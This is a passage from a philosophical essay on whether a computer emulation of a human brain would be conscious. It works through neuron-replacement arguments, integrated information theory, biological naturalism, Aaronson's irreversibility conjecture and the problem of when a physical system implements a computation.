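By Bayes' theorem, a report that is equally likely under both hypotheses does not favour either. The argument therefore depends entirely on how implausible it is, before any operation, that consciousness would fade or suddenly disappear.

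### A patient who is neither conscious nor unconscious

Mogensen challenges the third premise by suggesting that having a certain experience may just be having a certain pattern of activity across the brain, in the way that water just is H2O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it still counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one speck at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether a bronze statue stands on the pedestal, although there is definitely no bronze statue of anyone else there.

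On this view, the sentence "she is having her original experience" starts out true, later becomes neither true nor false, and ends up false. She never definitely has a duller experience, so she is never in Joe's position of being definitely conscious and badly mistaken. She also never goes from definitely having the original experience at one stage to definitely lacking it at the next.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. They would have to accept that a single neuron can determine whether a brain is conscious. Mogensen tries to make this seem less strange. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright until there is no sentence left. Perhaps whatever carries an experience can also fade gradually while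 the scene it presents stays vivid until the experience stops.

Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez defended sudden loss in 2024 with an equation. Let H be the vividness of experience and L a quantity that goes up with the number of active neurons:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness is steady only at H = 0 and where H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2, which has no solution once L falls below −1/4. At that threshold H is about 0.71, and if L drops any further, H falls to zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore extinguish a fairly vivid experience. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think that vividness obeys this equation, and that H still passes through every value on the way down, so the experience would still fade, though perhaps very fast.

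Mogensen's own proposal has a different weakness. Suppose the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first. The patient would presumably still hear the crowd but see nothing, so she would be conscious but unaware that she was blind. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that no brain region produces its part of the experience on its own, so that either the whole experience occurs or none of it does. His proposal also requires that there be borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers rejects and which are especially hard to accept for pain.

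Someone who already thinks consciousness is biological can give this response without contradiction. It gives nobody else a reason to think biology matters, and Mogensen does not claim otherwise. It also implies that, for part of the series, a patient discussing the game normally is neither conscious nor unconscious.

### Whether any part could replace a neuron

The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts the first premise. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she argues that a neuron's function limits what could perform it much more than philosophers had supposed. Besides passing electrical pulses, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through brain tissue, and to chemicals released by astrocytes, a type of glial cell. They also change their own structure, which affects how they respond later. A replacement would have to do all this as fast as a neuron,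 since timing is part of the function.

McLean imagines an engineer trying to build the chip. The chip needs detectors for every type of neurotransmitter all over its surface, and a stock of chemicals for making new neurotransmitters. To avoid running out, it has to recycle the molecules that arrive. The reactions are then actually taking place inside the chip, so there is no point in simulating them, and the engineer has more or less built a neuron.

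Chalmers replies that this doesn't affect the principle, which concerns only systems that do share the brain's organisation. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. But if no silicon system can share that organisation, the principle doesn't apply to emulations, so anyone who wants to use it for them still has to answer her argument.

There are two partial answers. First, many of Cao's difficulties come from fitting an artificial part into a living brain. A chip in the skull has to be as small and fast as the cells around it and has to release real chemicals. In a complete emulation, simulated nitric oxide can diffuse through simulated tissue, and the program can take an hour to simulate each second if the simulated surroundings slow down with it. Second, the match may not need to be perfect. Brains keep working although their cells are noisy and some of them die, and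 if a patient with approximate parts goes on making sensible judgments about her experience, it is still hard to believe that the experience is fading. Experiments would have to show how approximate the parts can be, and Cao's evidence suggests that the rules in Shiu's fly model are far too simple.

### From a part in the brain to a program

In the surgical story, chips in the skull act on one another as neurons do. An emulation is usually a program on a general-purpose computer, where a few processors read numbers from memory, update them and write them back. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes gradual replacement from scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer. An emulation made by scanning never passes through the intermediate stages. That alone doesn't weaken the argument, which needs only a possible series of stages, but the series has to end with a program.

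In the 1995 paper, Chalmers describes a gradual route from a brain to something like a computer. Tiny people replace the neurons, each following the rules for one cell. Then they double up, so that one person does the work of two and keeps written records of both cells' states. Eventually a single person does everything from a huge pile of notes, which is roughly how a processor works with memory. That person would not feel the patient's headache. The argument depends instead on the records, which still affect one another, through the person's work, as the neurons' states did. If experience disappeared during the doubling up, it would again have to fade unnoticed or vanish suddenly. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers argues more generally that computations specify patterns of causal organisation and that minds depend on such patterns.

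*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) sets a stricter standard for reproducing a computation. A program that simulates a network of neurons typically stores the strength of each connection as a number spread over 32 memory cells, some charged and some not. Brinz would count a machine as duplicating the network's computation only if each strength were represented by a measurable physical quantity proportional to it, and if neighbouring parts acted on each other directly. Some experimental chips with brain-like circuits might meet this standard, but an ordinary computer does not.

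Chalmers's more permissive definition requires a component to have the right number of states and to depend on other components in the right way. Together, 32 two-state cells have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, states. The seventh premise therefore holds if organisation in Chalmers's sense is what matters, and fails if experience requires parts that influence one another directly. Brinz's distinction doesn't show which of these is true. Searle would reject an earlier step in the argument, because he holds that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

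### A nation playing a brain

Long before Chalmers's paper, Block tried to show that the right organisation is not enough for consciousness. In the usual version of his 1978 thought experiment, the people of China play the neurons of a brain. Each person follows simple rules about when to send radio signals and to whom, and together they control an artificial body. China has about 1.4 billion people, so each would have to play about 60 neurons. Block found it bizarre that, if the right organisation is enough, the nation feels pain when the body stubs its toe, even though no citizen feels that pain.

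Some functionalists, including Dennett, accept that the nation would have a mind. The citizens would feel nothing unusual, but that doesn't count against the view, because single neurons don't feel a person's pain either. Chalmers points out that 100 billion cells do produce experience, which would seem just as bizarre if nobody knew about brains. He also extends the replacement argument to the nation. Surgeons could replace neurons with people outside the skull who communicate with the rest of the brain by radio, and Joe's predicament would arise again halfway through. The rest of the brain would have to slow down to match the people, who are much slower than neurons.

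Others can deny that the nation has a brain's organisation. Cao says this about two similar examples, an ant colony with a mind and the giant lookup table. On her view, a real ant colony could not perform the functions it has in the story, so it is no counterexample to functionalism. One could say the same of citizens with radios, who have nothing that works like nitric oxide or a growing synapse. However, a functionalist who gives this answer has less reason to be confident that a computer could have a brain's organisation.

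Chalmers's comparison with neurons weakens Block's intuition that the nation wouldn't be conscious, but it isn't evidence that the nation would be. People know from their own case that brains produce experience, and they have no such knowledge about nations. The thought experiment is more useful for showing what a functionalist is committed to. Someone who thinks an emulation is conscious because of its organisation can't rule out that the nation is conscious merely because it is spread out and made of people.

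### Two functional theories

The replacement argument does not show which functions matter. Scientific theories of consciousness are attempts to identify them, and it is fairly easy to work out what two of these theories imply for an unencrypted emulation.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. It starts from the fact that the brain does many things, such as recognising faces or parsing speech, without consciousness. Specialised systems do this work in parallel and compete to put information into a workspace, which can hold only a little at a time and broadcasts what it holds to all of them. On this theory, a person is conscious of something exactly when it is in the workspace and available to the systems that control memory, speech, planning and so on. In the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version, neurons with long connections form the workspace,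 and when something enters it, activity suddenly spreads across much of the brain.

All of these conditions concern which parts of a system affect which others. A faithful emulation reproduces those effects, so when information about a tomato wins the competition in the original brain, the corresponding information wins in the emulation and becomes available to the emulated systems for speech and memory. If the theory is true as stated, the emulation is therefore conscious of the tomato. According to Mogensen, Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant brain structures would not be conscious.

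According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if another mental state is about it. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, a mental state is conscious if the person has a thought that they are in it, and the thought seems to them immediate rather than inferred. Someone who learns that they are angry only because a therapist points it out does not yet feel the anger consciously. The higher-order thought need not itself be conscious; if it had to be, the theory would require an endless series of thoughts.

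A faithful emulation has states that play the same roles as the original person's perceptions and thoughts about those perceptions. If a state that plays the role of a thought is a thought, higher-order thought theory implies that the emulation is conscious. The theory also implies that Joe's case is impossible, because on Rosenthal's view how an experience seems depends on the higher-order thought. If Joe thinks that he is seeing vivid red, that is what it is like for him. Someone who believes that a thought's content depends on its history could still object that a newly started emulation has no thoughts about anything.

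The two theories have different implications for some incomplete emulations. Suppose engineers remove the emulation's capacity to represent its own mental states but leave the workspace running. Global workspace theory implies that the emulation still sees the tomato consciously, because information about the tomato still reaches speech, memory and planning. Rosenthal's theory implies that it does not, because the emulation can no longer represent itself as seeing the tomato.

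A biological theorist can accept the experiments behind global workspace theory or higher-order theory and still hold that the workspace or the higher-order thoughts must consist of living neurons. The experiments can't exclude this, because all the subjects had living brains. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used both theories in a 2023 report on consciousness in AI. They adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, largely for practical reasons, and did not argue that it is true. Their conclusions about which machines might be conscious depend on it, so it would be circular to cite the report as evidence that an emulation would be conscious.

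### How much detail an emulation needs

McLean once gave computational functionalism a probability of about 80% and now gives it about 30%. He distinguishes two claims its supporters make. The first is that a simulation reproducing the physics of a brain down to the atom would have the same experience as the brain. The second is that a simulation would also have the same experience if it kept only some coarser computation, fit on a computer on Earth and ran at least as fast as a real brain.

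His objection to the coarser kind is that the brain has no level at which a program runs separately from the hardware. Computers have such a level because people need to load new programs into them, but brains never need new programs loaded, and maintaining the separation would waste energy. He adds that neuron firing depends on details such as the paths of neurotransmitters and the state of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. His objection to the atom-exact kind is that there is an objective fact about what a system experiences but not about which computation it carries out. This objection concerns implementation and, if correct, counts against both kinds.

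McLean's argument about levels supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. A level of description is useful if the finer details can vary without changing what happens next by more than brains already tolerate, even if evolution didn't build that level for loading programs. Mitochondria, for example, may affect firing, but a model might still be able to represent them with a few numbers for the energy supply. McLean is right, though, that nobody has shown that such a level exists for a whole human brain.

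If an emulation's experience differed at all from the brain's, McLean would conclude that the program does not fully explain experience. But an emulation that experienced red slightly differently would still be conscious. McLean acknowledges that his objections apply much less to the weaker claims that a simulation would have similar experience or some experience.

The arguments for a conscious emulation therefore support different things for his two kinds of simulation.

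| Argument | Simulation exact to the atom | Emulation of a coarser computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fading qualia | Supports some experience, if the step from chips to a program is sound | Supports some experience only if equally coarse parts could replace neurons without upsetting the patient's thinking |
| Dancing qualia | Supports the same experience, apart from differences too small to notice | Supports similar experience, as far as the model keeps every difference that affects what the patient notices |
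| Global workspace theory | Implies consciousness of the same things | Implies consciousness if the competition and broadcasting survive, but leaves finer qualities open |
| Higher-order theory | Implies consciousness, if functional roles are enough for thoughts | Implies consciousness if the thoughts about mental states survive |

Cao's objection has almost no force against the atom-exact simulation, which leaves out nothing that a neuron does. But she also notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing power, and a brain contains vast numbers of proteins that interact constantly. Any emulation that engineers build will therefore be coarser. They could test it by omitting one process at a time, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, and checking whether the emulation still remembers, attends and describes its experiences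 as the original person did. If it starts to complain that colours look washed out, they have left out something that matters. If it reports no change, the omitted process made no difference to what it notices, and a functionalist would expect its experience to be much the same.

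## Theories on which the physical make-up of the machine matters

Searle compares a simulated mind to a simulated storm. A weather model stores numbers that stand for wind speed and rainfall, but it produces no wind or rain. To instantiate a storm, that is, to be a real case of one, a machine would have to move air and water. On Searle's view, an emulation of a woman with toothache likewise stores numbers that stand for the firing of her neurons, but it feels no pain.

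Other processes do take place when they are simulated. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) imagine a program that mimics the logic gates of a desktop calculator. If someone types in 2 + 2, the program really does add the numbers. A simulation keeps the abstract relations among a thing's parts but not its material. A simulated storm is only a description of a storm because it lacks water and moving air, but addition consists of the relations, so the simulation still performs it.

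When Searle compares a simulated brain to a simulated storm, he assumes that consciousness is among the things a simulation leaves out, which is what he needs to prove. The calculator example doesn't prove that a simulation can be conscious, because consciousness may not be like addition. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to say what consciousness needs that the running machine lacks. They allow that the missing element could be a chemical process or an electromagnetic field. Several theories propose an answer, and the most precise one concerns the machine's wiring.

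### What integrated information theory measures

Integrated information theory, or IIT, is mainly the work of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from experience and work back to the physical system behind it. They regard five features of experience as self-evident, including its unity. Someone who sees the word HONEYMOON has a single experience, not one of HONEY and another of MOON. Tononi and Koch infer that the physical system must be unified too. Its present state must limit its possible past and future states more than its parts do separately. Φ (phi) measures how much more.

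A simplified calculation with two switches, A and B, shows the idea. At every tick of a clock, each switch takes over the other's previous state. If A is now on and B is off, then a tick ago A was off and B was on. The pair's state picks out one past from four possibilities, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. A's state alone gives no information about A's own past, because it came from B, and the same is true of B. The information in the whole beyond its parts is

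2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

Suppose an engineer rewires the switches so that each keeps its own previous state. The pair still picks out one past from four, but now each switch picks out its own past from two possibilities, which is 1 bit:

2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits

The rewired pair is just two separate switches. The full theory includes a similar calculation for the future, compares every way of dividing the system, and uses the division that makes the least difference. It also takes into account what each subset of parts contributes. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published the current version in 2023. It measures Φ in units called ibits. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce two examples from the 2023 version, each with six on-off units. In one, signals travel mostly in one direction, and Φ is 0.48 ibits. The other has many feedback loops, and its Φ is 11,452 ibits.

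According to IIT, a system's Φ is its amount of consciousness, and its pattern of constraints is identical to what its experience is like. When several overlapping systems have some Φ, only the one with the most is conscious. Two people in conversation form a system with a little Φ, but each brain has far more, so there are only two minds. Tononi and Koch say the same about the population of the United States. The rule would also apply to Block's nation of people acting as neurons, which gives a reason for his intuition that the nation feels nothing.

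The theory also explains some facts about brains. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose most of it report no loss of consciousness. Its small modules work largely independently, so its Φ should be low. When researchers stimulate the cortex of a waking person with a magnetic pulse, activity spreads widely in a complicated pattern. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform. These findings connect consciousness with integration, but they are not measurements of Φ, which nobody can calculate for a brain. A global workspace theorist would also expect consciousness to fail when distant regions stop communicating.

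### Why a simulated value does not count

On Tononi and Koch's theory, consciousness requires real causal power, meaning physical parts that affect one another. A programmer could in principle calculate Φ for the network inside an emulation and get the same number as for the brain. Tononi and Koch argue that this wouldn't give the computer the brain's causal power, just as the simulated mass of a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer.

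Each transistor in the computer running the emulation receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few. Tononi and Koch therefore suspected that a computer would divide into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ and operating at the speed of the computer's clock.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, checked this for a computer small enough to analyse. They compared a network of four on-off units, called PQRS, with a basic stored-program computer of 117 units that simulated it with full functional equivalence. Chandaria and colleagues report that the network's Φ was 391.25 ibits and the computer's was under 6. This difference held whatever function the simulated network performed. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if IIT is true, a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly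 by simulating the neurons, without having the person's experience.

Going from 117 units to billions is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one if larger computers have the same sparse wiring. Kanai and Ma object that treating hardware elements as the units is a choice made from outside the system. Under IIT, however, the analyst must try every scale, from single transistors to large blocks of circuitry, and use the one with the highest Φ. This rule removes the choice in principle, but nobody can apply it to a real computer.

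If integrated information theory (IIT) is correct, a plain emulation on an ordinary computer does not consciously see the tomato. At most, fragments of the hardware have tiny experiences of their own. Encrypting the emulation makes no important difference, because encryption changes the software, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a computer would break down into parts without meaningful causal structure regardless of its software.

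IIT allows that some machines could be conscious. Cerullo (2015) reports in *The Problem with Phi* that Tononi and Koch claim an electronic device with a brain's connectivity and dynamics would be conscious. Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* that, on this theory, engineers could easily design systems with as much consciousness as they liked. Encryption would matter more for a device wired like a brain, because its circuits copy the way neurons act on one another, and calculating on ciphertexts would require different circuits. The encrypted version might therefore lose the structure that made the device conscious.

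This also shows which part of the neuron-replacement argument a supporter of IIT should reject. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to criticise Tononi and Koch's claim about simulated brains. Chips that affect one another as neurons do could preserve Φ, so the all-silicon woman may be conscious. Consciousness is lost later, when Chalmers's tiny people double up and one worker with a pile of notes takes over from many. Chalmers thought a sudden loss would be arbitrary because no known law contains such a jump, but IIT does contain one. Tononi and Koch predict that if surgeons gradually weakened the 200 million fibres joining the brain's hemispheres, a minimal further change would at some point split one mind into two. Supporters of IIT must still accept that the patient's reports in the doubling-up story would not change when her experience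 disappeared, which is a serious difficulty for the theory.

### The unfolding argument and Aaronson's circuit

Tononi and Koch also point out that a network without feedback can reproduce the inputs and outputs of any network with feedback for a limited number of time steps, though it usually needs many more units. The network without feedback has a Φ of zero. If it reproduced a human brain's inputs and outputs, it would behave exactly like a person but, on their theory, experience nothing.

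In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection, the unfolding argument.

1. Scientists have to test theories of consciousness against what subjects report or do.
2. For any network with feedback, there is one without feedback that produces the same reports and behaviour.
3. So no such test can show that the two networks differ in experience.
4. IIT implies that one may be richly conscious while the other is not conscious at all.
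5. So IIT makes a claim that scientists cannot test.

Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories of this kind are either false or unscientific. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied that their argument relies on a functionalist or behaviourist assumption about what can count as evidence. Tononi and Koch had already proposed testing integrated information theory on healthy humans first, then on monkeys and other cases close to ours, before extending it to machines. Scientists often extend a tested theory to cases they cannot observe, as physicists do when they accept what general relativity implies about the inside of a black hole.

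The reply answers the charge that IIT is unscientific, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. Even if every experiment on humans agreed with IIT, the same results would also fit a functional theory that describes the same feedback and applies to simulations as well. The gap is wider for an emulation than for the unfolded network, because an emulation reproduces the brain's internal steps as well as its outputs. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that, under IIT, two systems can go through the same internal states and still differ in Φ. Someone who thinks such a difference removes experience has to rely on the features of experience that IIT treats as self-evident, and on the inference from unified experience to unified hardware.

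In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the opposite objection to IIT, that it attributes consciousness too readily. His example, described in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, is a circuit that decodes Reed–Solomon codes, the error-correcting codes that let a CD player cope with scratches. Every part of the output depends on many parts of the input, so dividing the circuit destroys a lot of information. IIT apparently implies that a large enough version would be vastly more conscious than any human, although it would only correct errors.

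Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page rebuttal, subtitled "the conscious grid". He accepted that even a simple grid of logic gates could be conscious if it were big enough, and argued that intuitions about such things are no guide. Aaronson thinks a theory has to get the clear cases right, because people have nothing else to test it against. His objection is strong, since the experiments that support IIT all involve brains and lend little support to such an extraordinary claim about grids. But the objection concerns whether a high Φ is enough for consciousness. Someone could agree with Aaronson about the grid and still deny that the emulation is conscious, because the verdict on emulations depends on whether a high Φ is necessary.

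### The test against global workspace theory

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a direct test of IIT against the neuronal version of global workspace theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the design and predictions beforehand, and researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. They showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography (which detects the brain's magnetic fields) or electrodes already implanted in epilepsy patients.

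IIT's supporters predicted that the back of the cortex would carry information about the picture as long as it was visible, and that areas there would stay synchronised throughout. Workspace theorists predicted that the frontal cortex would also carry this information, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

Activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the picture did, but the sustained synchronisation was missing. The frontal cortex carried information about what kind of thing people saw, but little about some details, such as which way a face was turned. The second burst was mostly absent.

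Both theories got some important predictions wrong and others right. The missing synchronisation is a problem for IIT because, on that theory, connections among the active areas should hold an experience together. The results are of little help with emulations, because the predictions were about where and when activity would occur in living brains. IIT's supporters also needed extra assumptions to derive their predictions, since nobody had calculated Φ for the areas involved. A functionalist who thought that experience depended on processing at the back of the cortex could have predicted the same lasting activity, and would expect an emulation of that processing to be conscious.

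### Living matter

Biological naturalists think that consciousness requires a living, organic substrate, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains. IIT differs in that silicon with the right wiring would satisfy it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, the best-known recent defender of the biological position, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that computation is probably not enough and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

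Seth argues from the brain's function, which is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating its heartbeat, temperature, blood chemistry and so on. He thinks that emotions and moods are the brain's perceptions of how this regulation is going, and that other experiences develop from the same basis. Regulation continues down into single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves out of the materials they take in, and he sees no level at which the mind's processes separate from the processes of life. An emulation doesn't rebuild itself in this way, so on this view it is unlikely to be conscious. Encrypting it makes no difference, because the encrypted emulation is no more alive.

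A critic can accept Seth's account of what brains are for and still ask why the material must be alive. An emulation can include a simulated heart and simulated hormones, and regulate them by the same steps a brain uses. Seth can correctly answer that this regulation keeps nothing alive, but that doesn't show that being alive is what makes regulation feel like something. Every creature known to be conscious is alive and has a nervous system that regulates its body, so two possible causes always occur together, as in Block's harder problem. Seth also has to address the case of the woman whose neurons the surgeons replace with chips that don't rebuild themselves. His best response is Cao's, that no such chip could do everything a neuron does, although this is weaker against a complete emulation.

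Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru try to say more exactly what digital machines lack. Their position, biological computationalism, accepts that brains compute but claims that they do so in a way that digital computers do not. Like McLean, they think the brain has no separate level of software and saves energy by doing without one. Brains also combine discrete events, such as a neuron's firing, with continuous ones, such as the spread of ions through fluid and of electric fields through tissue. If consciousness requires this kind of computation, a plain emulation on a digital computer isn't conscious, however detailed. Neither is the encrypted one, which works entirely with discrete numbers. A machine with a suitable fluid or analogue substrate might be conscious.

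The obvious objection is that a digital program can approximate a continuous process as closely as anyone likes, and that noise limits how much precision a brain can use. For example, if a neuron's voltage varies over 100 millivolts and noise blurs it by 0.1 millivolts, the cell can distinguish about 1,000 levels, which ten binary digits can represent (2¹⁰ = 1,024). One possible reply draws on work by Hava Siegelmann, which Chandaria and colleagues cite, showing that idealised analogue networks with infinitely precise connection strengths could compute functions that no digital computer can. But real synapses are noisy, and nobody has found a brain that computes such functions. Milinkovic and Aru could instead say that continuity matters for experience even when it makes no difference to what the brain does next. They would then need a reason to think so, and the brain's efficiency doesn't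 provide one.

### Which biological claim would settle the question

These theories disagree about what in biology matters, and several others make related claims. Bradford Saad, co-author of the survey of expert opinion, looks for the claim they must all share to rule out conscious machines (*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, 2024). Saad rejects the most familiar candidate, that every experience is identical with a biological state, because a dualist might deny this and still rule out conscious machines by holding that the laws of nature connect experience only with living brains.

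He then considers the broader claim that every experience has a biological state sufficient to produce it. This also leaves out some ways biology could matter. Someone might think that seeing a tomato requires both certain brain activity and the right connection to a real tomato. The brain activity would not be sufficient on its own, but a machine without it would see nothing. Or experience might depend on a functional state that, under the laws of nature, only living tissue can produce.

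Saad's own proposal, the biological requirement, is that under the laws of our universe nothing can have an experience without having a biological state. Every view that rules out machine consciousness on purely biological grounds implies this requirement. The requirement does not cover views that rule out machine consciousness for other reasons, such as the claim that machines have no souls.

If the biological requirement is true, neither emulation is conscious, regardless of its program or encryption. Saad does not argue that the requirement is true, and he acknowledges that evidence against it could also be evidence against conscious computers. For example, scientists might discover that consciousness goes with a kind of information integration that non-living things can have but computers cannot. IIT makes almost exactly this claim, so rejecting the biological requirement is not enough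 to show that an emulation on an ordinary computer could be conscious.

It is also hard to say what counts as a "biological state". An artificial cell that took in nutrients and repaired itself would probably count, but it is less clear whether an electronic device that maintained its own circuits would. Someone who adopts the requirement because life matters must decide which features of life matter, and theories like Seth's differ from Milinkovic and Aru's on which ones do.

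### Aaronson's arrow-of-time condition

Aaronson has also suggested a condition that carbon and silicon could both satisfy. In a 2014 talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, he conjectures that a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records that nothing can undo. A Geiger counter does this when it turns the decay of one atom into an audible click. A brain might do it if random events in single ion channels sometimes determine whether a neuron fires. Aaronson proposes this only as a necessary condition, and does not think that it would explain why consciousness exists or that brains are quantum computers.

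Since nobody thinks a Geiger counter is conscious, he adds that a conscious system may have to lack a "clean digital abstraction layer". A system has such a layer if an outsider could copy a large-scale description of it without destroying the system, and then use that description to predict its behaviour very accurately, apart from random noise with known statistics. A computer has one, because anyone can copy the contents of its memory and run them elsewhere. Nobody knows whether a brain has one. A good enough copy might require details, such as the state of every ion channel, that no instrument could read without damaging the brain.

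Aaronson admits he has no independent argument for the condition and offers it because it would resolve several puzzles at once. Suppose a computer simulates someone's brain three times and takes a majority vote to catch errors. If simulations are conscious, it is hard to say whether this makes one mind or three. On Aaronson's proposal, it makes three only if the runs are tied to different sets of amplified events. The proposal also implies that a giant lookup table that nobody consults would not be conscious, and neither would a quantum computer that simulated a day of someone's life and then perfectly reversed every step. He points out that killing seems wrong partly because it is irreversible, whereas one can restore a program from a backup.

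A plain emulation fails Aaronson's condition. The computer gives off heat, which is irreversible, but its memory forms a clean layer above the microscopic details, which the program ignores. An encrypted emulation fails for the same reason, since one can copy ciphertext as easily as plaintext. Engineers might try to make the encrypted emulation conscious by connecting it to real microscopic fluctuations. Aaronson objects that the fluctuations would arrive unencrypted and leak information. The engineers could encrypt each fluctuation after amplifying it, but someone watching the hardware could read it before it was encrypted.

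At the talk, the audience objected that in some possible universes nothing is irreversible. In a universe with a reflecting boundary, every record would eventually come back and every event would be undone, so by Aaronson's condition no one there could be conscious. Aaronson replies that our universe seems to be expanding in a way that lets some records escape for ever at the speed of light. He accepts that it might take billions of years to find out whether a system had met the condition. If cosmologists discovered that he was wrong about the universe, he would abandon the condition, since it would be silly to conclude that nobody had ever been conscious.

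That answer is sensible, but it exposes a weakness in the proposal. If tiny robots one day copied brains perfectly, people would have the same reason to give up the requirement about abstraction layers. The conjecture therefore avoids this problem only while nobody knows how to copy a brain. Even if brains turn out to be impossible to copy, it will still be unclear whether that has anything to do with experience. At present, the support for the conjecture is that it gives tidy answers to puzzles, some of which IIT and the biological requirement also answer.

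### Experience in the chip itself

Some physicalists and panpsychists go further and argue that if a digital computer has any experience, the experience belongs to its hardware. Their argument has five steps.

1. There is some general rule that connects physical states with experiences, and it applies to brains and computers alike.
2. Other things being equal, people should prefer the simplest rule that fits what they know.
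3. A rule about software has to pass from electric fields to voltages, from voltages to bits, and from bits to the variables in a program, and at each stage someone has to choose which physical differences count.
4. A rule about hardware can pass directly from the physical state to the experience.
5. So the rule is probably about hardware.

The neurophysiologist Susan Pockett identifies consciousness with certain patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field. If she is right, the field inside a computer chip might also involve some kind of experience. The field around neurons can slightly affect when neighbouring neurons fire, but engineers design chips so that stray fields do not disturb the bits, so any experience in the chip would have almost no influence on what the program did. If an emulation said "I see red", it would be correctly describing its simulated visual system, but its words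 would not be evidence about any experience in the chip.

On this view, the hardware running an unencrypted emulation may have some experience, but there is no reason to expect that experience to resemble a human's. Encryption changes which transistors switch and how often, so it could alter the hardware's experience. It would not harm or help an emulated person, because there was no emulated person having experiences even before encryption.

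The appeal to simplicity is hard to assess, because nobody has written down either kind of rule. A field theorist must also explain why an MRI scanner, whose magnetic field is far stronger than the brain's, doesn't transform patients' experience. The theorist can answer that a steady field lacks the right kind of pattern, but each such answer makes the rule more complicated. A functionalist can also dispute the claim that software depends on someone's choices, since a bit in a computer's memory affects what the machine does next whether or not anyone calls it a bit.

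## When a physical system counts as running a computation

A functionalist who thinks that an emulated woman feels toothache because a computer runs her brain's program has to explain what counts as running it. A program is a set of rules about abstract states, while the computer's states are physical, such as voltages. The computer runs the program only if its physical states can be paired with the program's states so that the physical changes match the program's steps.

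If any pairing will do, a rock can run the woman's program, and at the same moment it can run the program of someone enjoying a swim and every other program. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, the rock then has every experience that a computation can produce. Functionalists therefore need a definition of implementation that includes the computer and excludes the rock. McLean's objection to atom-exact simulations is that there is no objective fact about which computation a system carries out, which implies that functionalists can't have such a definition.

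### How a clock can seem to run a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how the argument works and where he thinks it fails.

Suppose such a machine has three states, A, B and C, and a button. Each minute it moves from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A. If someone presses the button, it goes to A next, whatever state it is in. Nobody presses the button between 12:00 and 12:07, and an ordinary clock stands beside the machine.

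| Clock | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

Suppose 12:00, 12:03 and 12:06 count as state A, 12:01 and 12:04 as B, and 12:02 and 12:05 as C. Under this pairing, the clock went through the same states as the machine in the same order, so it seems to have run the machine's program.

A rock's state in each minute can take the place of a time on a clock. Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. For a program with a billion steps, we only need to divide the rock's history into a billion intervals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the idea back to Ian Hinckfuss, who imagined that so much happens among the molecules in a pail of water that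 the pail might, by chance, briefly run a human being's program.

Putnam accepted that an object can't run a program with inputs and outputs unless it has suitable inputs and outputs. But he argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs runs every program that would produce those outputs from those inputs. Functionalism would then imply behaviourism. A chatbot that always answered exactly as the woman would answer would be running her brain's program as much as a faithful emulation would.

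Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor, so the wall is running WordStar. He added that if the wall is big enough, it is also running any program that a brain runs.

### Other inputs and separate parts

Chalmers agrees that such pairings fit what happened, but objects that a program also has rules for what would have happened otherwise. If someone had pressed the button at 12:01, the machine would have gone from B to A. The clock would still have shown 12:02, which the pairing counts as C. Pressing the button makes no difference to the clock, so the clock doesn't run the machine's program.

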